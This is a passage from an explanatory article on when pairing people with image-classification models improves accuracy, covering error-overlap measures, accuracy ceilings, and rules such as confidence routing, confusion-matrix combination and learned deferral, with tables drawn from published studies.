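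The type of training seems to matter at least as much as size. In a table by Jaini and colleagues, a version of the 22-billion-parameter network reached 0.26, while CLIP reached 0.28 with a far smaller network. The highest value was 0.31, for Imagen, which Google built to generate pictures from text. To classify an image with Imagen, Jaini and colleagues added noise to the image and had Imagen reconstruct it once for each category, with a caption such as "a bad photo of a dog". They took the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original as the answer. On cue-conflict images, the error patterns of models of this kind resembled people's more than they resembled those of ordinary classifiers. But averaged over all 17 distortions, even Imagen was well below the human-human level.

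Athreya and Malladi tested much newer models in a 2026 study of Gestalt grouping, the way people see separate marks or bare outlines as whole objects. Their 45 models included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and 34 of the 45 named silhouettes more accurately than people did. Only four of those 34 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5) reached 0.489, the average κ between two people. The median κ for the other 30 was 78% of that average.

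| Observer | Accuracy on silhouettes | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| CLIP | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.696 | 0.292 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.787 | 0.395 |
| GPT-5 | 0.785 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.787 | 0.389 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.838 | 0.372 |
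| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.821 | 0.478 |

The study's title, *More Accurate, Less Human*, overstates its results. Across all 45 models, the more accurate ones tended to have higher κ, but the rank correlation was only 0.38. In 37% of pairs of models, the more accurate one had the lower κ. For example, SigLIP and CLIP both learned from images paired with text, but SigLIP was more accurate and had a lower κ. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict either more or less overlap with human errors.

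κ rose with size from GPT-5 Nano to Mini to the full GPT-5. Among successive versions of Claude Opus it fell sharply after 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 5 likewise had a lower κ than Sonnet 4.6 (0.319 against 0.471). A newer version from the same company can thus change how much a model's errors overlap with people's, even if its accuracy barely moves.

These differences rest on only 80 images. The accuracies and κ imply that an average person was right where Opus 4.6 was wrong on about four silhouettes (5%), and right where Opus 4.7 was wrong on about six (7.5%). When Athreya and Malladi scored each person against the other nine, the scores ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. Opus 4.6 falls inside that range, so the four highest values don't show that a model can be more typical of people than people are.

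Silhouettes were also the task on which networks already had the most in common with people in 2020, so the newest models may not be as close to people on other images. Earlier multimodal models, for example, were not as close when reading charts. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) used correlations rather than κ to compare which questions people and models got wrong on six tests of reading graphs. All the models agreed with people far less than people agreed with each other, including GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model that was the closest to people when the comparison covered every question.

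### Why a second model may add less than a person

The 2021 benchmark also helps explain why networks share so many errors. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that training datasets contain shortcuts, such as a background or texture that usually goes with a category. Networks trained on the same dataset would learn the same shortcuts, whatever their design, and fail on the same images when the shortcuts stop working. To test this, the researchers compared ResNet-50 with four other networks.

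| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised images | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another convolutional network | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| A small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| BagNet-9, which uses only tiny patches of the image | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

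Stylised images are photographs repainted with the texture of a painting, which makes texture a poor clue to the object. Training the same network on them reduced the shared errors more than switching to VGG-16 and keeping the usual training images. The difference was small on silhouettes. Some of the low values may also reflect unequal accuracy, because a network trained on stylised images has an advantage on them. The results are consistent with the shortcut explanation but don't prove it.

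In the running example, the person gets 800 of the 1,000 images right, including 91 of the 150 that the model gets wrong. Suppose a second model replaces the person and gets 850 right, the same number as the first model. If the κ between the two models is 0.7, the second model is right on only 38 of those 150 images. If it got 900 right at the same κ, it would still be right on only 58 of them. The person could correct more of the first model's errors, despite being less accurate overall, because the κ between the person and that model is only 0.2.

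If two models each get 850 right, κ between them must be 0.29 or less for the second to offer as many possible corrections as the person. For ResNet-50 and VGG-16, κ was well above 0.29 on all five kinds of image. For the two versions of ResNet-50 with different training images, it was below 0.29 on three. Anyone choosing a second model for its different errors should therefore prioritize different training data over a different design, then measure κ between the two models on the images the team will see.

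Models with different names may share a component. Many vision-language models consist of a language model attached to an encoder, a network that first converts the image into numbers. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that such models made similar errors to one another on cue-conflict images, and that their errors resembled those of their encoders. Two products that use the same encoder are therefore unlikely to be independent checks on each other.

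Models from different companies can differ greatly, though. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested versions of GPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude on which way the symbols on an eye chart pointed. On a chart where every symbol pointed up, GPT was almost always right, while Claude and Gemini in their fast modes were almost always wrong. When they erred, Claude tended to answer "down" and Gemini "right", so a second model would have been very useful on this chart.

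The four models agreed more when they reasoned at length before answering. Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement among more than two observers, rose from 0.37 to 0.53 when calculated on the models' answers. Grok and Gemini also became more accurate with extended reasoning, so some of the extra agreement came from more correct answers rather than more shared errors. A team that switches on extended reasoning in both of its models would need to measure their error overlap again.

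## Calculating how much a team could gain

The ceiling is the accuracy a team would reach if it chose the right answer whenever either partner had it. The team would then be wrong only on images that both partners get wrong, so the ceiling is one minus the share of those images. In the running example, the ceiling is 1 − 0.059, or 94.1%, which is 9.1 percentage points above the accuracy of the model alone.

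### The effect of overlap on the ceiling

Given the two accuracies and κ, the share of images that both partners get wrong is

(1 − p1)(1 − p2) + κ(1 − expected agreement) / 2.

The first term is the share expected if errors were independent, and the second is the extra share due to overlap. In the running example, the sum is 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.29 / 2 = 0.059. The other cells can be found by subtraction from each partner's total errors.

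Now suppose that both accuracies stay the same but κ rises to 0.6.

| | κ = 0.2 | κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 709 | 767 |
| Only the person right | 91 | 33 |
| Only the model right | 141 | 83 |
| Both wrong | 59 | 117 |
| Ceiling | 94.1% | 88.3% |

The person could now correct at most 33 of the model's errors instead of 91. At these accuracies, every increase of 0.1 in κ lowers the ceiling by 1.45 percentage points. At the highest possible κ, about 0.83, the person is wrong on every image the model gets wrong, so the ceiling is the model's 85%.

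The ceiling is a proportion, so its margin of error is easy to calculate. For the running example, the margin is about ±1.5 percentage points with 1,000 images and ±3.7 points with 160.

*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) calculated the ceiling for a similar pair on small photographs in ten categories. The person's labels were 81.9% accurate and the model's were 85.0% accurate, and the ceiling was 95.8%. Replacing the person with a second model that was 90.0% accurate lowered the ceiling to 92.3%. These figures imply a κ of about 0.1 between the person and the model, and 0.56 between the two models.

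A simple rule that used the person's label when the model's confidence was low reached about 90% accuracy, closing less than half the gap between the model's accuracy and the ceiling. The models had learned from crowd workers' labels, which contained many errors. Models trained on correct labels are far more accurate on these photographs, so a person would have much less to add.

### Knowing whom to believe

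The ceiling can be high even if the second partner adds no useful information. In a task with two categories, a coin toss would be right on about half of the model's 150 errors. Pairing the model with a coin would therefore give a ceiling of about 92.5%, although a coin toss gives no information about when to overrule the model.

To get closer to the ceiling, a team has to recognise which partner is right. In the running example, exactly one partner is right on 232 images. A team that always sides with the model gets 141 of these right, or 61%, and 850 images right overall. A team that picks a partner at random gets about 116 of them right and 825 overall, which is the average of the two partners' scores. To reach 880 overall, a team would have to get 171 of the 232 right, or 74%.

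At a κ of 0.6, exactly one partner is right on only 116 images, and the model is right on 72% of those. The team now has half as many chances to improve, and it must choose the right partner on more than 72% of these images to beat the model.

Confidence can help with this choice. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for complementarity: the partners must make different errors, and their answers must be more accurate when their confidence is higher.

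Even perfectly calibrated confidence doesn't guarantee a gain. When a calibrated partner gives answers a 95% chance of being right, 95% of those answers are right. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) studied fixed rules that turn the calibrated probabilities of two or more partners into a yes-or-no answer. They proved that any such rule will do worse than the least accurate partner on some task, unless it essentially always follows the same partner.

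A partner's confidence may no longer be calibrated once we know the other partner's answer. Suppose a model gives cancer a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 scans, and 95 of them do show cancer. A person disagrees on only five scans, with a confidence of 0.8, and these are the five without cancer. A rule that follows the more confident partner would be wrong on all five.

Under the theorem, a team may still gain on any particular task, but it needs to know more than how well calibrated each partner is. According to Peng and colleagues, the methods that succeed rely either on independent predictions or on data about how the partners behave together. A team can collect this data by having both partners label images with known answers.

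The one exception is complete certainty, because a calibrated partner that gives an answer a probability of 1 can't be wrong and can safely overrule the other partner. Peng and colleagues compare this to sports in which a machine makes only the calls it is certain about.

### Two partners who are each right 80% of the time

A simple model shows how much of the gap below the ceiling a team can close by using confidence. Suppose two categories are equally common and each partner gets a noisy reading of the evidence. A positive reading favours the right category, and a negative reading favours the wrong one. The readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0.842 and standard deviation 1, so 80% are positive. A partner is more confident when its reading is further from zero.

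The latent correlation (ρ) is the correlation between the noise in the two partners' readings. The best rule for equally accurate partners is to add their readings, which amounts to following the more confident partner when they disagree. The sum has a mean of 2 × 0.842 and a variance of 2(1 + ρ), so the joint accuracy is

Φ(0.842 × √(2 / (1 + ρ))),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is the two-category case of an equation by Steyvers and colleagues.

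| ρ | κ | Ceiling | Disagreements settled correctly | Best joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96.0% | 76% | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 92.4% | 67% | 84.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 88.7% | 61% | 81.9% |

At a ρ of 0.7, the ceiling is still almost nine percentage points above either partner, but the best rule gains only two points. Partners with highly correlated evidence tend to disagree when both readings are close to zero. Neither partner is very confident in these cases, so the difference in their confidence is of little use in determining who is right. The table also shows that ρ and κ are not interchangeable, since a ρ of 0.4 corresponds to a κ of only 0.23 at these accuracies.

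The calculation assumes that both partners report their confidence exactly. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) considered a device that gives only a yes or no, such as an alarm. The person can still weigh the alarm against their own evidence but can't tell a strong warning from a weak one. By their approximation, two partners who are each 80% accurate and have uncorrelated evidence could reach about 86%, compared with 88% if both reported their confidence exactly. If the person's confidence were also unavailable, the team would have no basis for settling disagreements and would stay at 80%.

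Meyer and Kuchar found that the gain is largest when the two partners are about equally good. In accuracy terms, one of their examples pairs a person who is right 69% of the time with an alarm that is right 84% of the time. Even the best use of both would be right only about 85% of the time.

### How far apart the accuracies can be

When the partners differ in accuracy, the calculation uses a separate signal strength for each, h for the person and m for the model. Signal strength is how far a partner's evidence favours the right category on average, relative to the noise in that evidence. It was 0.842 for both partners in the previous example. In a two-category task, a partner's accuracy is Φ of its signal strength. With more categories the conversion changes, but a stronger signal still means higher accuracy.

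Steyvers and colleagues derived the strength of the best combination for three kinds of pair:

- Two people: h√(2 / (1 + ρHH))
- Two models: m√(2 / (1 + ρMM))
- A person and a model: √((h² + m² − 2ρHM·h·m) / (1 − ρHM²))

Here ρHH is the latent correlation between two people, ρMM between two models, and ρHM between a person and a model. The mixed pair is more accurate than both other pairs exactly when the third expression is the largest. This requires the person and the model to have similar accuracies, though a lower ρHM allows a larger gap in accuracy.

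Suppose ρHM is 0.33, ρHH is 0.62 and ρMM is 0.71, which are close to the values Steyvers and colleagues estimated. If the person is right 80% of the time in a two-category task, the model's accuracy must be between about 75% and 88% for the two together to outperform both a pair of people and a pair of models. If the model is less accurate than that, a second person would help the first more than the model does, and if it is more accurate, a second model would add more than the person does. If ρHM were zero, the range would widen to between 66% and 98%.

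This is a stricter test than beating the better partner. With the same correlations, a person with 80% accuracy and a model with 95% could reach 95.3% together, slightly better than the model alone. But two models with 95% accuracy could reach 96.2%, so the human-model pair fails the test.

In this theory, the best combination almost always beats the better partner by at least a little. If the model is the better partner, the squared strength of the pair exceeds that of the model by

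(h − ρHM·m)² / (1 − ρHM²).

This is zero only when ρHM equals h / m, the ratio of the weaker strength to the stronger, so equally accurate partners can gain at any ρHM below 1.

We can apply the same formula to the running example if we assume two categories and normally distributed evidence. A κ of 0.2 then corresponds to a ρ of about 0.38, and the best joint accuracy is 87.4%. A κ of 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.86, and the best joint accuracy is 85.1%. The ceiling of 88.3% at this κ would allow the person to add 33 correct answers, but the best rule would add about one.

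### When higher correlation helps

If the partners' accuracies are very unequal, raising ρ can increase the joint accuracy. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time and the person 65%. The best combination is right 95.4% of the time when ρ is 0, 95% when ρ is 0.23, which is no better than the model alone, and 96.5% when ρ is 0.6.

In this example, the person's evidence is a weak guide to the right category. But if the same noise affects both partners, the person's reading helps estimate how much of the model's reading is noise, and a formula can subtract that part. When ρ is above 0.23, stronger support from the person for the model's answer makes that answer less likely to be right. Using the person's reading this way requires precise confidence signals and a reliable estimate of ρ, and few people would think to do it, so it isn't a good reason to look for a model that shares the person's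 errors.

Unequal partners can also do worse together than the better one would alone if they don't allow for the difference in their abilities. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* models two people who share their confidence. In this model, the pair's strength is the sum of their strengths divided by √2, so the pair beats its better member only if the weaker one has more than about 41% of the better one's strength. In the example with accuracies of 65% and 95%, the weaker partner has only 23%, and the pair's accuracy would be about 92%.

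*The role of metacognition in human social interactions* reports that experiments confirmed the loss. When researchers added noise to what one member of a pair saw, the pair did worse than its better member, even if the same person always received the noisier signal. The loss disappeared when researchers had the partners communicate their confidence through a non-verbal system, but equally able partners gained less this way than through free discussion.

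### When the person doesn't know how good the model is

The calculations so far treat the accuracies and correlations as known. Byun and Wilder consider a person who knows how the model's numerical forecasts relate to their own, but not how closely those forecasts match the true outcomes. This is realistic for someone with a new model, because they can collect its forecasts easily but may have to wait a long time for the outcomes.

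Their rule first removes the part of the model's forecast that the person's own forecast already predicts, then adds a small multiple of the remainder to the person's forecast. The rule is safe if the errors aren't positively correlated and the model tracks the truth to some minimum degree, because the remainder is then certain to contain useful information.

With positively correlated errors, the rule can guarantee an improvement only if

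γ < δ × v.

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two partners' errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the model's forecast and the truth, and v is the share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is due to error. If δ is 0.5 and v is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2. For a more precise forecaster with a v of 0.1, γ must be below 0.05, so good forecasters can safely use the model in fewer cases. Meeting this condition guarantees only that the team will outperform the person working alone, which is weaker than complementarity.

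Byun and Wilder tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on two forecasting benchmarks. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments. They then tried prompts meant to make the model's errors less like people's. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation.

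That combination involved prompting the model for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments, and it lowered the correlation between the model's errors and people's to −0.34. The model's own forecasts became less accurate, but combining them with the human forecasts reduced the mean squared error from 0.0052 to 0.0049. With the ordinary prompt, the model's errors were positively correlated with people's, so a gain was not guaranteed, but combining the forecasts still reduced the error to 0.0051.

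These proofs concern numerical forecasts and decisions about whether to invest in a project, so they don't apply directly to image categories. But the published κ values between people and vision models are also mostly positive, so a team that knows little about its model shouldn't assume the favourable case.

### The claim of a single threshold

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that a team can beat its better partner if the correlation between the partners is below a threshold. Above that threshold, they say, no rule that uses the partners' answers and confidence can achieve a gain. For two partners with 80% accuracy, they put the threshold at 0.8. They calculate the correlation between the partners' lists of right and wrong answers, so for equally accurate partners it equals κ rather than ρ.

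Guo and colleagues also give a formula for the best joint accuracy. For equally accurate partners with uncorrelated errors, it is

a + (1 − a) × Φ(d / √2),

where a is the accuracy of each partner and d is twice the strength used above. For two partners with 80% accuracy, d is 1.683, and the formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.883, or 97.7%. But independent partners with 80% accuracy are both wrong on 4% of images. The rule that Guo and colleagues describe always picks one of the two answers, so it can't exceed the ceiling of 96%. Under the normal distributions that they assume, the best it could do is 88.3%.

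The formula also fails for weak partners. If both partners answer by tossing a coin, a is 0.5 and d is 0, and the formula gives a joint accuracy of 75%, but no rule for combining two coin tosses can exceed 50%. The formula adds the errors that the rule corrects but doesn't subtract the right answers that the rule discards.

The threshold has a similar problem. For equally accurate partners, the published expression reduces to a² / (1 − a). At 80% accuracy this is 3.2, which is four times the stated value of 0.8 and above 1, the maximum for a correlation. Guo and colleagues say the expression holds only for partners near chance, yet they apply the simplified threshold to partners with 75% and 80% accuracy.

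The Gaussian example also contradicts the claim that gains are impossible above the threshold. For two partners with 80% accuracy, an error correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.96, and the best combination still reaches 80.2%. Such a small gain would rarely justify adding a second partner, but gains shrink gradually as the correlation rises rather than stopping at a threshold.

In the data that Guo and colleagues analysed, pairs below their correlation threshold gained 4.2% on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3% (confidence interval −0.2% to 0.8%). This supports the view that less correlated partners gain more, but a gradual decline in gains as correlation rises could produce the same averages, without a sharp drop at the threshold.

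For tasks with 16 categories, Guo and colleagues lower the threshold to about 0.2. The error correlation in the running example is 0.203, so a team that applied this threshold to a 16-category task would conclude that it couldn't gain anything. It would give up on the 91 images that only the person gets right without checking whether confidence could identify some of them.

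## Combining the two answers by a fixed rule

A fixed rule combines two separate answers into one, in the same way for every image. Rules differ in how much information they use besides the two answers, and therefore in how much data a team must collect to set them up.

| Rule | From the person, for each image | From the model, for each image | To estimate beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence routing | An answer, on the routed images only | Confidence in its top answer | One threshold |
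| Confusion matrix | An answer | A probability for every category | The person's typical errors and a calibration setting |
| Both confidences | An answer and a confidence rating | Confidence in its top answer | Each partner's accuracy at each level of confidence |
| Full Bayesian model | An answer and a confidence rating | A probability for every category | The strength of both partners' evidence and its correlation |
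| Learned deferral | An answer, on the deferred images only | A probability for every category | A second model that predicts where the person will be right |

### Sending low-confidence images to the person

Confidence routing uses the model's answer when the model's confidence reaches a threshold and the person's answer otherwise. Suppose the model in the running example is below the threshold on 200 of the 1,000 images. It gets 110 of those right, and the person gets 130 right. Routing them to the person raises the team's correct answers from 850 to 870. The person corrects 55 of the model's errors but gets 35 images wrong that the model had right.

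The best threshold is the confidence level at which the model and the person are equally likely to be right on the same images. With a higher threshold, the person would take over images on which the model is more reliable.

Routing works only if the model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, measure this by the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

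They also derive a formula for the team's accuracy. For a person who is right 80% of the time, it gives 86.2% with a model that has 85% accuracy and a sensitivity of 0.65. With a model that has 80% accuracy but a sensitivity of 0.85, it gives 88.6%. The formula assumes that the person's accuracy doesn't depend on the model's confidence. If the images that are hard for the model are also hard for the person, the gain is smaller.

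Two tests on text show how routing can fail. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu and colleagues raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of items, but the model's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong, so it couldn't be used to pick out those items. Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, with a ceiling of 78.0% against 65.3% for the model alone, but none of the broader range of routing methods they tried improved accuracy consistently across tasks.

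### Routing on small photographs

Routing did better in a test by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. Three crowd workers had labeled each photograph. The researchers trained models on 40,000 photographs and tested them on another 10,000. They used thirteen training methods, either designed to cope with wrong labels or included as baselines, and the models' accuracies ranged from 84.5% to 90.0%.

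The models' accuracy rose steeply with their confidence, while people's accuracy on the same images rose only slightly. People were more accurate than the models on images where the models had low confidence, which supports routing those images to people. But the models also did badly on images that people took a long time to judge or disagreed about, so human difficulty would be a poor signal for handing an image to the model.

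The table shows what different second partners added to a model with 84.96% accuracy.

| Second partner | Its own accuracy | Ceiling | Accuracy with confidence routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.88% | 95.82% | 90.05% |
| Majority of three people | 90.97% | 97.13% | 93.15% |
| Another model | Up to 89.95% | 92.34% | 87.33% |

Combining a person's answers with the model's raised accuracy by 5.09 percentage points. The best choice of second model raised it by only 2.37 points, although every alternative model was more accurate than the person.

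These gains are measured against the first model, which makes some of them look larger than they are. Routing to a majority of three people gains 8.19 points over the model but only 2.18 over the three people alone. The most accurate single model reaches 89.95% on its own, which is better than the pair of models (87.33%) and almost exactly the same as the weaker model with its human partner. Replacing the weaker model with the most accurate one would have achieved about as much as adding a person to it. Adding a person to the best model still raised its accuracy to 92.66%, compared with 91.14% for adding a second model.

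The people in this test made surprisingly many errors. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) reports a human error rate of 4.62% on other photographs from CIFAR-10, compared with about 18% here. The pattern of errors also suggests inattention. If errors in the three labels for each image had been independent, the majority vote would have been right on about 92% of images, and it was right on 91%. Images that are hard for people would have produced more shared errors.

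Some of the diversity in this test may therefore come from careless labelling rather than from people and models seeing the images differently. A careful person working alone might have reached about 95%, well above the routed team. The models had also learned from careless labels, so the result is better evidence that routing can improve poor labels than that people can improve on a well-trained classifier.

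### Using the person's record of errors

Kerrigan and colleagues combine all the model's probabilities with the person's confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true category. If the person answers i, the combined probability of category j is

φᵢⱼ × mⱼ / Σₖ (φᵢₖ × mₖ).

Here mⱼ is the model's calibrated probability for category j, and φᵢⱼ is the share of images in category j that the person labels i. The denominator sums over all categories so that the results add up to 1. The rule uses only the row of the matrix for the person's answer.

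Suppose the person says dog, while the model favours cat.

| True category | Model's probability | Share the person calls dog | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.0700 | 0.26 |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.2000 | 0.73 |
| Bear | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The team answers dog. The person says dog eight times as often for dogs as for cats, so the model would have to give cat more than eight times the probability of dog to change the result. In an example from the paper, a person called a bear a dog, but the model gave bear a calibrated probability of 0.78. The combined probability of bear was still 0.74, so the team's answer was bear.

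A cruder version uses only the person's overall accuracy. If the person is 80% accurate across 16 categories, it spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 15 wrong labels, or about 1.3% each. The model's label would replace the person's only if the model rated it more than 60 times as likely, even for a cat that people often mistake for a dog. Kerrigan and colleagues found that this version needs very little data but fits less well than the full matrix.

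A combining rule can do better if it also uses the model's probabilities. A weighted vote between two partners can't improve on both, because it always follows the one with more weight. In one test on CIFAR-10, the person's error rate was 4.62% and the model's was 6.10%. Using both error records but only the model's top answer gave 4.71%, no better than the person alone. Using the model's calibrated probabilities cut the error rate to 2.78%. The people in this test were fairly careful and the model was trained on the standard labels, so bad labelling doesn't fully explain the gain.

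As few as ten labeled images can be enough to set up the rule. That is far too few to fill a matrix with 100 cells, so the method starts by assuming that the person is usually right and that their errors are spread evenly across the wrong labels. With ten images, the result mostly reflects that assumption. Particular confusions, such as cats with dogs, show up only as the team adds more labeled images.

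Kerrigan and colleagues also offer a version that needs no true labels. It estimates the labels and the person's error rates together from the two partners' answers, but it needs more human answers to work well. It also assumes that the partners' errors are unrelated, so it could treat a shared error as the true label.

### Results on noisy photographs

Many tests of these rules use ImageNet-16H, a dataset created by Steyvers and colleagues. It contains 1,200 photographs, each shown at four noise levels (80, 95, 110 and 125), for a total of 4,800 images. The 145 participants gave 28,997 answers, at least six per image. The researchers used five networks (AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19) and gave each between zero and ten rounds of extra training on noisy images, which produced 20 variants.

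Kerrigan and colleagues applied their rule to versions of VGG-19, using one randomly chosen human answer for each image.

| Noise level | Person | VGG-19 | Combined | Gain over the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 4.0 points |
| 95 | 85.9% | 87.4% | 92.1% | 4.7 points |
| 110 | 77.0% | 84.5% | 88.4% | 3.9 points |
| 125 | 60.2% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 2.4 points |

The combination was more accurate than either partner at every noise level, including the highest, where the person was almost 18 points less accurate than the network. The human answers came from many people, so the confusion matrix describes a typical participant. A team with one regular reviewer could use that person's own matrix once it has enough of their answers.

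The formula assumes that the person's answer and the model's answer are independent once we know the true category. This is less realistic under heavy noise, which can mislead both partners at once. Kerrigan and colleagues found that the remaining dependence between the two answers rose from 0.12 at the lowest noise level to 0.31 at the highest, on a scale where 0 means none. On CIFAR-10 it was at most 0.04.

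When this assumption fails, the rule counts the same evidence twice. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the rule can make even a perfect model worse. If the model's probabilities already reflect everything in the image, a person who sees only that image has nothing to add, but the formula still changes the probabilities.

The model's calibration affects how much weight the person's answer gets. Temperature scaling, the usual method, raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher T makes the model less confident, so the person's answer counts for more, while a very low T leaves the person with almost no influence.

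On ImageNet-16H, Nalisnick and colleagues found that the best-calibrated version of VGG-19 never gave the best combined predictions. They then ran a test on skin lesions, using other classifiers to simulate people. The best-calibrated model gave the most accurate combination when the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but the worst-calibrated model did so when the simulated person used the same image as the model.

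Calibration is still a good starting point. In Kerrigan and colleagues' tests, it improved the combination at three of the four noise levels for VGG-19 and at all four for GoogLeNet. But a team with enough labelled images should choose the temperature that makes the combined answers most accurate, then check the result on other images.

### Weighing both partners' confidence

A person can also say how confident they are. The rule that Li and Steyvers tested on ImageNet-16H first replaces each partner's confidence with that partner's actual accuracy at that confidence level. If the person's high-confidence answers are right 95% of the time, a rating of "high" counts as 0.95. For the model, they divided the confidence scale into ten equal ranges and calculated the accuracy in each. The team then follows the partner with the higher value.

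Across 4,000 pairings of participants with network variants, teams tended to be more accurate when either partner's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, even after controlling for both partners' accuracy. Some less accurate participants made better partners than more accurate ones because their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

This rule estimates each partner's accuracy separately, so when the two disagree, it can favor the one less likely to be right, as in the cancer example in the previous section. A team can check for this by counting how often each partner was right in past disagreements at each combination of confidence levels, if it has enough such cases.

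*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* uses logistic regression to fit a weight to each partner's answer and confidence. The method can handle any number of partners. At the highest noise level on ImageNet-16H, adding a person to one or two networks always improved accuracy. On a task of predicting the results of neuroscience studies, the regression took seconds on a desktop computer, while the full Bayesian model would have taken 12 to 13 days.

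### The full Bayesian model

In the model by Steyvers and colleagues, each partner has a hidden score for every category on each image, and the score for the right category tends to be higher. The two partners' scores have a latent correlation (ρ), which allows for evidence that misleads both. A network's scores determine its probabilities. A person's scores determine, with some random variation, which category they choose and how confident they say they are.

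The researchers fitted these relationships to images with known labels, then estimated the true labels of other images from the two partners' answers. They used one set of parameters for all participants, so the model didn't adjust for how careful or overconfident each person was.

The estimated ρ was about 0.4 between a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Mixed pairs were more accurate than pairs of people or pairs of networks, especially at high noise. The main exception was AlexNet, the weakest partner, which did not always beat a second person because its errors lowered the pair's accuracy more than its independence raised it. This is the limit on differences in accuracy described in the previous section.

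Steyvers and colleagues also removed parts of the information to see what each part contributed. The error model accounts for the mistakes each partner tends to make in particular categories. The results are averages over the five networks.

| Information besides the two answers | Noise 80 | Noise 95 | Noise 110 | Noise 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 63.6% |
| Error model | 90.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 67.4% |
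| Person's confidence | 90.3% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 68.6% |
| Network's confidence | 92.5% | 89.5% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| Error model and network's confidence | 92.8% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% |
| All three | 93.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 74.8% |

All three together add 11.2 percentage points at the highest noise level and 3.8 at the lowest. The network's confidence is the most useful, perhaps because it covers all 16 categories while the person rates only the answer they chose. The three provide overlapping information. The person's confidence alone adds 5.0 points at the highest noise level, but only 1.0 when the rule already has the other two. Since these averages include weak networks, they don't show that the combination beats the best partner.

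On these image data, the logistic regression study found no benefit from using confidence. Human-machine teams did equally well without it, and network-only teams did slightly better. But the test compared average accuracy across teams with very different members, so it could easily miss an improvement of one point. In the neuroscience task, ignoring confidence clearly lowered accuracy. Asking for a confidence rating takes little effort, and a team can drop it later if it doesn't improve the answers.

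### Learning when to defer

A single threshold treats all images with the same model confidence alike. Suppose the model is 0.70 confident on both a photo of a dog in an unusual pose and a photo of a badly lit street. If people get 90% of images like the first right and 50% of images like the second, only the first should go to a person.

Learned deferral makes this distinction with a second model, called a rejector, which estimates the person's chance of being right on each image. The image goes to the person if that chance is higher than the vision model's. Nalisnick and colleagues show that this rule minimises the team's error rate when both estimates are accurate enough to identify the better partner on each image.

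Such estimates require human answers to many kinds of images. Kerrigan and colleagues note that an earlier deferral experiment on CIFAR-10 used relatively many human labels, while their own rule needed few. The more specialised the person's knowledge, the finer the distinctions the rejector must learn. If it learned them all, it would contain much of that knowledge, and the team might no longer need the person.

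The rejector also can't use information that only the person has. Suppose a doctor sees the patient's record as well as the scan. Among scans that look alike, the doctor is right 95% of the time when the record is informative and 55% when it isn't, and each case is equally common. The doctor's average accuracy is therefore 75%, so the rejector assigns all these scans to a model with 80% accuracy. A rule based on whether the record is informative could assign only the scans with informative records to the doctor and reach 87.5%.

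Rules that combine answers avoid this problem because they use the doctor's actual answer, which reflects the record, but they require the doctor to read every scan. Deferral reduces that work, so it suits teams with many images and little human time.

### Averaging scores in face matching

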